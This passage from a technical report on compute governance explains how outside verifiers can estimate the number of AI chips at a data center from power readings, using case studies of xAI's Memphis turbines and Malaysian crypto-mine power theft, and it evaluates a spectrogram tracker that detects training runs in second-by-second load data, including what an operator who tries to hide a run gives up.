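| Language model, 13 billion parameters | 7.92 | 78% | 93% |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors | 8.43 | 83% | 100% |

The highest reading in any test was 8.48 kilowatts, 17 percent below the rating. The language-model result is the most relevant to a large training run, although that job only fine-tuned an existing model on one server. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), a follow-up that added data from a second facility and from multi-server jobs, reports a highest job average of 7.79 kilowatts. Both sets of measurements cover only H100s, and liquid-cooled servers might draw less because they need less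 fan power.

This gap lets an operator fit more servers into a building than its rated capacity suggests. Brookhaven designed its racks for five such servers at 10.2 kilowatts each, with a safety margin. Latif and colleagues calculated that a sixth would fit without reducing that margin. A verifier who divided the rack's design load by the server's rating would not count the sixth server.

### What 100 megawatts could mean

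The general conversion from site power to chips is:

$$N = \frac{S \times L}{\text{PUE} \times p}$$

$N$ is the number of chips and $S$ is the site's power capacity. $L$ is the load factor, the average share of that capacity the site draws, which Epoch says is typically 60 to 80 percent. $p$ is the average power drawn by one chip plus its share of the server, network and storage power.

A facility meter already records $S \times L$, so its reading replaces the numerator, and $p$ must then be the chip's actual draw rather than its rated power. Suppose a site with 100 megawatts of capacity and a PUE of 1.3 runs at a load factor of 70 percent, so its meter shows 70 megawatts. Dividing that reading by the PUE and the rated power of an H100 gives about 37,000 chips, although the site may have been built for 53,000.

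The table estimates how many chips a data center is running when the only information is a meter reading of 100 megawatts. It covers four generations of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers. NVIDIA rates the A100 server at 6.5 kilowatts. The *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) gives 14.3 kilowatts for the B200 server, and *DGX B300* gives about 14 for its successor. The rated draw per chip includes Epoch's 14 percent for networking and storage. The fourth column is calculated with every server running at its rating and a PUE of 1.3. The low end of each range uses a PUE of 1.4 with servers at their rating, and the high end uses a PUE of 1.2 with servers at 46 percent of their rating, the draw in Brookhaven's small-batch test.

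| Chip | Rated draw per chip (kW) | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips at full rating | Range of chips | Range of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 83,000 | 77,000–196,000 | 25,000–63,000 |
| H100 | 1.45 | 1 | 53,000 | 49,000–125,000 | 49,000–125,000 |
| B200 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 38,000 | 35,000–89,000 | 80,000–203,000 |
| B300 | 2.00 | 2.27 | 39,000 | 36,000–91,000 | 81,000–207,000 |

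Across all four models, 100 megawatts could correspond to 35,000 to 196,000 chips, or 25,000 to 207,000 H100-equivalents. The upper ends are somewhat too high, because the power draw of network equipment would not fall as far below its rating as that of the servers. They also assume that the other generations draw as far below their rated power as the H100 does, which the Brookhaven tests can't establish.

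Measuring in H100-equivalents also hides some differences between chips. The B200 and B300 have the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 is 50% faster in 4-bit calculations when it can't skip zeros. Two sites with equal H100-equivalents could therefore run 4-bit models at different speeds.

### Idle, capped and stored chips

A declared chip model removes the largest source of error. If the verifier knows that the site holds only H100s, the range is 49,000 to 125,000 chips, a factor of about 2.5, down from a factor of eight in H100-equivalents. If it also knows that the servers are training language models at the rate measured in Brookhaven, the estimate is about 68,000 at a PUE of 1.3, and most of the remaining uncertainty is in the PUE.

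Company plans also leave the chip count uncertain when they don't name the chip model. When SpaceX raised its capacity target, The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* estimated the total at well over one million of NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin chips, and possibly over two million if the whole expansion used them. SpaceX had not disclosed its mix of chips.

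Even with the model declared, power is much better evidence that a count is too low than that it is too high. No H100 server at Brookhaven drew more than 8.48 kilowatts. At that draw and a PUE of 1.3, a site needs about 64,000 H100s to reach 100 megawatts. An operator who declared 50,000 would have to explain the remaining 21 megawatts. The site might have other computers, a worse PUE than the verifier assumed, or undeclared chips.

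An operator who declared 100,000 H100s at the same site could claim that many of them were idle or doing light work, and power readings could not disprove this. A server training a language model at Brookhaven drew as much power as four idle servers. Chips that are switched off or still in their boxes draw no power, so a registry would have to find them by inspection.

Operators can also lower the power draw of working chips. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists the B200's power limit as "configurable up to 1000 W". Setting it to 700 watts would cut a fully loaded server's draw from 14.3 to about 11.9 kilowatts, so the same power reading could come from 20 percent more chips, each running more slowly. Cloud companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as a shortage of grid power, so a low draw per chip is weak evidence of cheating.

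If the PUE could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.4, the IT power behind a 100-megawatt reading is uncertain by about 12 megawatts, enough to run nearly 10,000 H100s at the highest measured draw. A submeter on the computing equipment would remove this source of uncertainty.

### Where power stops singling out a data center

These calculations begin with a site that somebody has already found. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a site could be before methods like Epoch's fail to find it. They conclude that outsiders can detect most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

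They put the power of such a facility at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s and their servers draw while training. With networking and cooling, the facility meter would show closer to 15 megawatts.

A site of this size stands out partly because it could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large chiller plants that normally serve much bigger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers suffice, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have those. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The limited evidence from satellite images is consistent with this. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged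 from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence. This is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. A verifier could conceivably investigate that many sites. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, and a load that small also resembles those of millions of ordinary mid-size commercial customers.

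Even a steady 10-megawatt load may not be a data center, because refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Utility records can be used to list possible data centers, but confirming them requires images, permits or a visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10,000 figure is based on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The two do not think a verifier could rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if an operator actively hides them.

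The detection limit is also better stated in megawatts, because newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Ten megawatts of IT power support about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio, and would support about 23,000 at the ratio Epoch projects for Google Omaha in 2028. A cluster at the US export rule's threshold of 750 H100s is already far too small to identify from its power use.

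Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at identified sites. Epoch more recently estimated that its identified sites held 45 percent of global AI computing capacity as of November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second a share of computing power, and Epoch favors large new sites, which hold faster chips. Some of the increase is probably real, because Epoch has kept adding sites.

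Ownership is easier to trace than location. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch could assign 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers below 100 megawatts, but warns that there are many of them and that together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI computing power.

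## Electricity that does not pass the utility meter: the Memphis turbines and illegal crypto mines

Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's tracking, had no utility power in May 2026. Its electricity came from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, so a verifier who asked the Memphis utility for the site's readings would have learned almost nothing. SpaceX's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, draws on both the grid and its own turbines. The turbine power there is harder to notice because the utility's meter records a large and plausible load. Illegal cryptocurrency mines take their power from the grid, but the customer's meter does not record all of it.

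### Thirty-five turbines at Colossus 1

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, announced Colossus 1 in June 2024. It moved into a former factory and brought in mobile gas generators because the grid could not supply it in time. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks energy projects, the first cluster was running four months after the generators arrived.

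Neighbors noticed the turbines first. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, then asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's air permits, and the department found none. In August, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported the department's answer that temporary turbines did not need permits. Later that month, the law center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) listed four turbines of 16 megawatts and at least 14 of 2.5 megawatts, a total of at least 99 megawatts.

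In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit covering 15 turbines. On April 9 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35, with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running. Two weeks later a second flight with a thermal camera found more than 30 running, according to the timeline in the center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

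An ordinary aerial photograph shows how many turbines there are, and a thermal image shows which are hot at that moment, but neither measures how much electricity they produce.

The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying 150 megawatts to the site in May 2025, and xAI had asked for another 150. With all 35 turbines at full output, the site would have had 572 megawatts available, and the utility would have metered 26 percent of it. The site probably never drew that much. If the turbines averaged half their capacity, the total would have been 361 megawatts, and the utility would have metered 42 percent. At the earlier rate of about 53,000 H100s per 100 megawatts, the metered supply would correspond to roughly 80,000 chips and the 361-megawatt total to 190,000.

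xAI did remove turbines as its grid supply grew. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association whose statement Teslarati quotes, said that about half would keep running until a second substation opened in the fall of 2025. The health department approved the 15-turbine permit on July 2, although thermal images from the day before showed 24 still on site (Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports both). The permit obliges xAI to keep records of when those 15 start, stop and burn gas. By May 2026 Cleanview could find only 12 in satellite images, with about 198 megawatts of capacity, alongside what it believes is a full 300 megawatts from the grid.

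Colossus 1 also has 119 Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries. Cleanview puts their output at roughly 120 megawatts, or about one megawatt each, but its timeline for the same site gives 324 megawatts for 168 units in May 2025, or nearly two megawatts each. Both figures could be right, since a battery can release the same energy quickly or slowly, so counting batteries from above gives a poor estimate of their power.

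### The power plant in Southaven

Images of the Colossus 2 building show neither a substation nor turbines. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* explains that xAI had bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and put the turbines there. The Greater Memphis Chamber had correctly said that no turbines would stand in Memphis. A verifier who searched only utility records, air permits and satellite images for Tennessee would have missed the entire power supply.

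Mississippi's environmental regulator knew about the turbines because xAI's consultant emailed it updates, which became court exhibits when the NAACP sued in April 2026. These updates were a kind of informal declaration, but they lagged behind the turbines' arrival. On September 6, 2025, the consultant described a plan for 17 turbines. A list it sent in November shows that 18 had been on site since August 29, according to a letter to Musk from Representative Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee.

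NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) also contains aerial and thermal photographs taken on the same day, and in January 2026 reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* gives the latest count. Together they show how the fleet grew:

| Date | Turbines on site | Seen running | Evidence |
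|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | at least 9 | Aerial and thermal photographs (NAACP) |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | 15 | Thermal drone footage (Floodlight) |
| May 9, 2026 | 57 | – | Company's court exhibit (Pallone) |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | – | Satellite image (Cleanview) |
| June 2026 | 60 | – | Company's court exhibit (Pallone) |
| November 2026 | 69 | – | Coverage of the court ruling (La Nación) |

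The satellite count in May came within two or three turbines of the company's own figure, but this method works well only with a recent image. When the NAACP filed its suit, the groups behind it believed that 33 turbines were on site, and the regulator later confirmed 46.

Converting a turbine count into megawatts adds another error. The complaint puts the capacity of the 27 turbines at a minimum of 495 megawatts, using 13 megawatts for each of the 14 smaller Solar turbines. Cleanview rates the same model at 16.5 megawatts. In September 2025 the consultant had reported 400.5 megawatts for the first 18 turbines, which is the exact total if the Solar units produce 16.5 megawatts each, the ten General Electric units 25 each, and the remaining machine 35. At those ratings the 27 turbines could produce 566 megawatts, 14 percent more than the complaint's figure.

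The thermal photograph from October 31 allows a rough check on Epoch's October estimate. Five Solar and four General Electric turbines were running, and at full output they could have produced between 153 and 183 megawatts, depending on which ratings apply. Epoch had recorded 239 megawatts of IT power for October 19, excluding cooling. The camera may have missed some running machines, or the new chips may have been well below full load. Since Epoch's figure is for what the site could support, both figures can be correct.

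By June 2026 the utility clearly supplied none of the site's electricity. At a peak PUE of 1.4, Epoch's figure of 946 megawatts of IT power for that month would have required about 1,320 megawatts for the whole site. The company told the court that its turbines could generate at least 1,445 megawatts, and Scientific American put the plant's capacity at about 1,775 by July.

### How the dispute stands

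Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that turbines on trailers counted as mobile and could run for up to a year without air permits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines are stationary sources, but the state kept its interpretation. xAI responded to the NAACP's request for an emergency shutdown by arguing that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

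The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to end it, citing military use of the company's AI. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The regulator said it was not a party and the order did not bind it. On November 30 the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). Nobody has yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

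The company says it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, which has had a permit since March 2026 (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*). It has also asked the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis, to serve Colossus 2 directly (Hardiman, *SpaceXAI asks for more power*). If both plans go ahead, Colossus 2 will draw power from both the company's own plant and the grid, a mixed supply like Colossus 1's.

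The permit fight matters for estimating load because permitted turbines, such as those at Colossus 1, produce running records. The exempt turbines in Southaven did not have to, and most of what the public knows about them came from flights, satellite images and the lawsuit. A study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis area rose 3 percent after xAI arrived, which suggests that something was burning gas, but the signal is far too faint to convert into megawatts.

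### On-site generation in 2026

Many other companies plan to do the same, though few have started. *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (Shimel, 2026) counts about 90 gigawatts of announced on-site, or "behind-the-meter", generation for US data centers, of which about 2 gigawatts is operating. Cleanview's May figure for the two Colossus sites is 1.5 gigawatts. If the 2 gigawatts includes temporary turbines, one company owns about three quarters of the operating capacity.

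Around 75 percent of the power that data centers plan to supply for themselves would come from natural gas, according to a Cleanview report that Floodlight cites. The larger projects differ in ways that matter for metering:

- GW Ranch in West Texas, whose data-center site Amazon has acquired, has an air permit for up to 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation. It is due to produce its first power in early 2027 and will at first run separately from the Texas grid.
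- Meta and the developer EdgeConneX have 736 megawatts of gas generation under construction near New Albany, Ohio.
- At the Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle, the developer Crusoe has applied to build a 933-megawatt gas plant for two buildings, while four others would use the grid.
- At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the utility Entergy would build the gas plants, so the electricity should still pass through a utility's meter.

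Goodnight would be the most misleading of these for a verifier with only utility data, because the readings would cover four of its six buildings and give no sign that two were missing. Crusoe has also applied to connect 265 megawatts of wind power there under a net-metering arrangement, which subtracts generation from load at the grid connection. A single net reading would then be lower than the load by the wind farm's output.

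Koopmanschap and Barten classify power monitoring as a method that needs the utility's cooperation. But if a site has its own power plant, even a fully cooperative utility can't give the verifier a complete record of the site's electricity use.

### Stolen electricity in Malaysia

In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity utility, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit (US$1.1 billion) to illegal cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, and had found 13,827 premises where this was happening. An earlier official figure of 3.4 billion ringgit covers 2018 to 2023, so the two overlap and can't be added.

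These figures are the utility's estimates of power it failed to bill, and their size is plausible. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the loss comes to about 10 billion kilowatt-hours, equivalent to a constant draw of about 200 megawatts nationwide, or 740,000 kilowatt-hours for each of the premises. If a typical mine ran for a year before inspectors arrived, it drew an average of about 84 kilowatts, as much as eight H100 servers at full rated power.

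Legal mines are far bigger than the illegal ones in Malaysia. The 137 American mines on the EIA's list have an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The Malaysian mines fit in shops and houses, and were far too small for satellite images to help find them. Tenaga still found thousands of them because it could meter the same electricity twice.

Electricity reaches a neighborhood through a substation and a local distribution line, or feeder. Tenaga has been installing smart meters at substations, which lets it compare what a line delivers with what its customers' meters record:

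$$\text{missing energy} = \text{energy into the line} - \text{sum of customers' meters} - \text{line losses}$$

Suppose a line delivers 400 kilowatt-hours in an hour, its customers' meters add up to 310, and the utility expects to lose 20 as heat in the wires. No working meter recorded the remaining 70 kilowatt-hours. A mine runs day and night, so the gap it causes, unlike one from a single bad meter reading, persists at four in the morning, when metered use is lowest and wire losses are small.

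The comparison narrows the search to a street, and inspectors must then find the building. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Malaysian teams were using drones to look for unusual heat and handheld sensors to check for unusual power use, and that miners moved between vacant shops and abandoned houses to avoid them. Tenaga recorded 610 cases in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. The rise could reflect more theft, better detection or both, and nobody knows how many mines the inspectors missed. The comparison also fails where a theft is smaller than the error in the estimated line losses, or where too few customers on the line have reliable meters.

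In Kuwait, power use in the district of Wafra fell by 55 percent after raids in spring 2025 on homes used for crypto mining, according to the electricity ministry. The drop was large enough to see in the district's total without a careful estimate of losses, but the ministry could attribute it to mining only because it knew the date of the raids.

A feeder meter can expose a customer whose own meter reads low, but it can't detect on-site generators such as the Southaven turbines, whose electricity never entered a utility line.

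### The site energy balance

A complete reading has to account for every route by which electricity enters or leaves the site. Over any period:

$$\text{site load} = \text{grid import} + \text{on-site generation} + \text{storage discharge} - \text{storage charging} - \text{export}$$

Each term needs its own meter:

| Term | Meter | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Grid import | Utility's meter at each grid connection | Readings from the substation that feeds the site |
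| On-site generation | Electricity meter at the output of each turbine, engine or solar array | Fuel-flow records and the gas supplier's bills |
| Storage discharge and charging | Two-way meter between the batteries and the site's wiring, with a separate total for each direction | Comparison of the two totals over a month |
| Export | Two-way meter at the grid connection, with export recorded separately from import | Grid operator's records |

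Fuel records are useful because the gas supplier usually has its own meter and a reason to read it correctly. Turbines of the kind used in Memphis turn roughly 35 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, so producing 100 megawatts takes about 286 megawatts of gas, or some 23 million cubic feet a day. Turbines are less efficient below full output, so a verifier who applies the full-load figure will tend to overestimate the electricity produced. This is the safer error when estimating an upper limit on computing. The check is weaker where the operator also controls the gas supply, as it might in a gas-producing region like West Texas.

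Batteries affect how well the utility meter reflects a site's load over hours more than over months. If Colossus 1 imports 250 megawatts, generates 120 and discharges 80 from its batteries, its load is 450 megawatts, and the utility meter records 56 percent of it. If an hour later import and generation are unchanged but the batteries are recharging at 80 megawatts, the load is only 290 megawatts, and the meter reading is the same. Over a month, charging and discharging nearly cancel, apart from a loss of perhaps 10 percent of the energy that passes through the batteries. Batteries can also hide load changes that last only seconds, which matters for detecting training runs.

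Commercial meters are accurate to well under one percent, so a missing source or load is a much bigger danger than an imprecise reading. At Colossus 1 in spring 2025, leaving out the turbines would have missed more than half the load, assuming the turbines ran at half output. Tenaga finds such omissions by measuring the same electricity at two points. A verifier could do the same by comparing the total from the supply meters with the total from submeters on the computing halls and cooling. If the halls and cooling use more than the recorded supply, the site has an undeclared source. If the supply is larger by more than the expected losses, something on the site is using power that the submeters don't cover.

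An operator could keep the two totals equal by leaving out both a building and the generators that power it. Both totals would then be too low, and the verifier would need an aerial photograph, a gas bill or a site visit to find out.

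## Detecting a training run from the facility's power feed

A site's energy balance shows how much electricity it used but not what the chips did with it. Evidence of that has to come from second-to-second changes in the site's load.

### Why the whole site swings together

Developers spread a large training run over thousands of GPUs that work in lockstep. In each iteration, every GPU processes its own small batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then exchange their results, and none can begin the next iteration until the slowest has finished. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and less during the exchange, when its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

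*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) presents readings from racks of H100 servers during a large production run at Microsoft. It reports that a chip's power draw can fall from near its rated maximum to near idle, once a second or once every few tens of seconds depending on the size of the job. The swings in these readings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

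Chips training in lockstep change their power draw together, so the swings add up. If each of the 1,024 H100s in the earlier example dropped from 700 to 490 watts at every exchange, the site's load would fall by about 215 kilowatts each time, an eighth of the 1.7 megawatts at the grid connection. If the chips weren't synchronized, most of the rises and falls would cancel, and the total would typically vary by about 7 kilowatts. With 100,000 H100s in lockstep, the swing would be 21 megawatts. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026), the servers' power supplies stop a facility's load from changing in less than about 50 milliseconds, which leaves a one-second cycle intact.

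Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this pattern into a model so that they could study its effect on power grids. In simplified form, the power drawn by a training run is:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_{\text{peak}}} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{while the chips calculate} \\ 0.7 & \text{while they exchange results} \end{cases}$$

Each run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations a second, and calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each iteration. The full model adds random variation to the timing and to both power levels. The 30 percent drop is an average from earlier measurements and a more conservative assumption than the fall to near idle that Choukse and colleagues describe.

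### A simulated site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this model to test whether a verifier with a single meter on a site's power supply could detect a large training run when the site had declared inference. They had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated readings for both training and inference.

At the simulated training site, one dominant run takes 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. The honest site has the same small jobs, but inference takes the place of the dominant run. The small jobs cause a few weak, regular power fluctuations at the honest site too, so the detector can't flag every regular fluctuation.

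Ko and Zhu vary the length of each iteration at random around a fixed cadence. In practice the cadence also drifts, because one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues added this drift and tested the detector on cases ranging from a steady cadence to one that drifted across most of the range they searched.

Kimpson and colleagues also had to build their own model of inference, because Ko and Zhu leave it out. The model starts from a steady load at half of peak power and adds irregular fluctuations from generating text, which are spread over 0.1 to 4 Hz because the mix of requests changes at every step. The size of these fluctuations rises and falls over several seconds, and short bursts occur when new prompts arrive. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, so that inference has more power than training at the frequencies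 they search, but no regular rhythm.

### Following a drifting beat

The detector looks for that beat in five minutes of readings. It divides them into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how much of the fluctuation in each frame falls at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 Hz in 23 steps of 0.0625 Hz. A training run appears as a bright line near its cadence, and the line bends if the cadence drifts.

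Each cell gets a contrast $L$, the logarithm of its power divided by the median power in its frame. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in the site's load from passing for a line. The detector then scores every possible path across the grid, one frequency per frame, and keeps the best:

$$V = \frac{1}{N_t}\,\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j j} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

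$N_t$ is the number of frames, and $k_j$ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame $j$. The first sum rewards a path for staying on bright cells. The second subtracts a penalty for each step up or down between frames, with $\lambda$ set to 1. A training line with 20 times the median power adds about 3 to the first sum in every frame, so following it one step to the side still leaves a gain of about 2. Noise also produces bright cells, but their frequencies jump from frame to frame, so the penalties for following them cancel most of the gain.

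There are about $10^{49}$ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method that engineers have used to track submarines by sonar, finds the best one without trying them all. It moves through the frames in order and stores only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies, which takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The detector always returns a best path, even when there is no training, so it declares training only when the score exceeds a threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues chose this threshold so that 1 percent of honest five-minute observations would exceed it. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold.

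### Detection rates and the slowest usable meter

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every simulated training run whose cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent of those with the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. An approximation of the best possible test, which used the typical spectra of both kinds of site, detected every run. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent of runs whose cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz. Each rate comes from 200 simulated traces of each kind, so the 1 percent threshold depends on the two or three highest scores among the honest traces and could shift somewhat with a new set.

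These results assume 20 instantaneous readings a second. Slower meters work until they reach a fairly sharp limit:

| Readings per second | Averaging window | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | about 100% |
| 2 | none | about 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 0.5 | none | no better than chance |

Averaging power over one-second windows removes the whole cycle of a typical run, while half-second windows keep about 64 percent of a 1 Hz swing. The minimum sampling rate in the table is less certain, because it depends on how the meter filters its input. A meter that takes two readings a second can't represent a cycle faster than 1 Hz, so a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up in its readings as 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still follow it, since 0.7 Hz is also within its range. But many instruments filter out changes too fast for their sampling rate,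 and a meter with a sharp filter of that kind would need about 3.4 readings a second. A verifier buying new meters would do well to specify at least ten.

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute observations. That would be unworkable if every alarm led to an inspection. Kimpson and colleagues therefore rate how unusual each observation's score would be at an honest site and convert the rating into a number that averages about 1 for honest sites and is larger for suspicious ones. They multiply these numbers together through the day and declare training when the product passes 1,000. In theory this limits the chance of ever flagging an honest site to one in a thousand. In 2,000 simulated honest days, three set off an alarm. Two observations in a row that were more suspicious than all 5,000 honest reference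 scores would trigger the alarm, so the test could flag an undisguised run within about ten minutes.

### Billing meters and grid recorders

Most sites' existing meters are far too slow to capture the power swing in each training iteration. A 15-minute billing interval covers about 900 iterations of a typical run, and averaging over it leaves less than 0.05% of the swing. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which are also too long.

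Operators' own systems may not be fast enough either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta manages power at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The control system reads power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, because it is meant to keep circuit breakers from tripping, and breakers tolerate short spikes.

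Grid operators have reliability reasons of their own to install faster instruments. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports large loads that dropped away or oscillated within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. In May 2026, NERC sent utilities an alert with seven recommended actions, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The sixth is for transmission owners to install fault recorders at data centers and similar loads, or to get access to the customer's existing recorders. Fault recorders store detailed electrical measurements that engineers use to reconstruct disturbances.

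The alert asks for continuous recording at a lower resolution and faster recording when a disturbance occurs. Only the continuous record would help a verifier, because an ordinary training run may never trigger the faster recording. NERC leaves the sampling rate to be set site by site, so nothing guarantees two readings a second. Utilities had to report their progress by August 3, 2026, but they face no penalty for failing to act.

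The same alert asks grid planners to find out what each facility is used for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, with percentages where it has several uses. This information is close to one line of a compute declaration. The alert also asks planners to treat a change of use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, as a reason to repeat their studies. A utility that followed all of these recommendations would have both a statement of use and a fast power record for the same site, and a verifier that trusted the utility could compare them.

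Mandatory rules are coming, but they may not cover recorders at first. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC in July 2026 to file standards for computational loads by December 31, and NERC (2026) lists data centers' ability to stay connected during a disturbance as a high priority. NERC's draft registration criteria start at 20 megawatts, enough for about 12,000 H100s if each needs as much power as in the 1,024-chip example. That is roughly the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outside detection to start failing.

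In Texas, too, the rules on high-resolution measurement are separate from the proposed rules for data centers. On August 1, 2026, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, began applying new terms on where fault recorders and phasor measurement units must be installed. Phasor units typically report 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than the tracker needs. ERCOT's *Partial Implementation Details of NOGRR255, High Resolution Data Requirements* (2026), which gives the start date, doesn't mention data centers. A separate ERCOT proposal covers how data centers would have to behave when the grid's voltage or frequency changes. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records the comments on that proposal from the Data Center Coalition, Tesla and others.

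Fast measurements on the utility's side can let engineers trace a power disturbance to a single customer. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes a 2025 investigation in which the Virginia utility Dominion Energy traced a sustained oscillation to one of several data-center campuses on the affected substations. The oscillation's frequency was 14.7 Hz, about fifteen times that of typical training iterations, so training iterations are unlikely to have caused it.

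### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues also tested an operator who wants to hide a run. They assume the operator knows the detector, the threshold and the type of meter, and controls everything behind the meter but can't tamper with it. They tried eight strategies at 46 settings in total. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of five-minute observations at 43 of the settings. The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, and one strategy hid 88 percent of observations from them without slowing the chips.

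Two strategies hid more than half of the observations from the tracker. Neither reduced the speed of the chips, but both made the model learn less from each unit of computation. The researchers measured the extra computation needed to reach the same quality of model:

| | Less costly strategy | More costly strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute observations hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Extra computation needed | 93% | 267% |
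| Runs caught within 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within 24 hours | 87% | 100% |

The last three rows use the day-long test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. The strategy that wastes less is the bigger threat because it also hides runs better. Of the 200 runs that used it, 26 went undetected for a full day. For 25 of those, the evidence did not build up over time, so running this test for longer would not catch them.

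A 93 percent overhead means that an operator with 10,000 hidden H100s can do about as much training as it could openly with 5,200. That would probably deter a company with a tight budget, but a state prepared to spend billions on evasion might accept it. The figure is uncertain because it comes from a model with 30 million parameters trained on one A100, far smaller than any frontier model, and it fell to 81 percent when the researchers retuned the training settings. Nobody knows whether the overhead grows or shrinks at larger scale.

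### Simulated sites, look-alike loads and other rhythms

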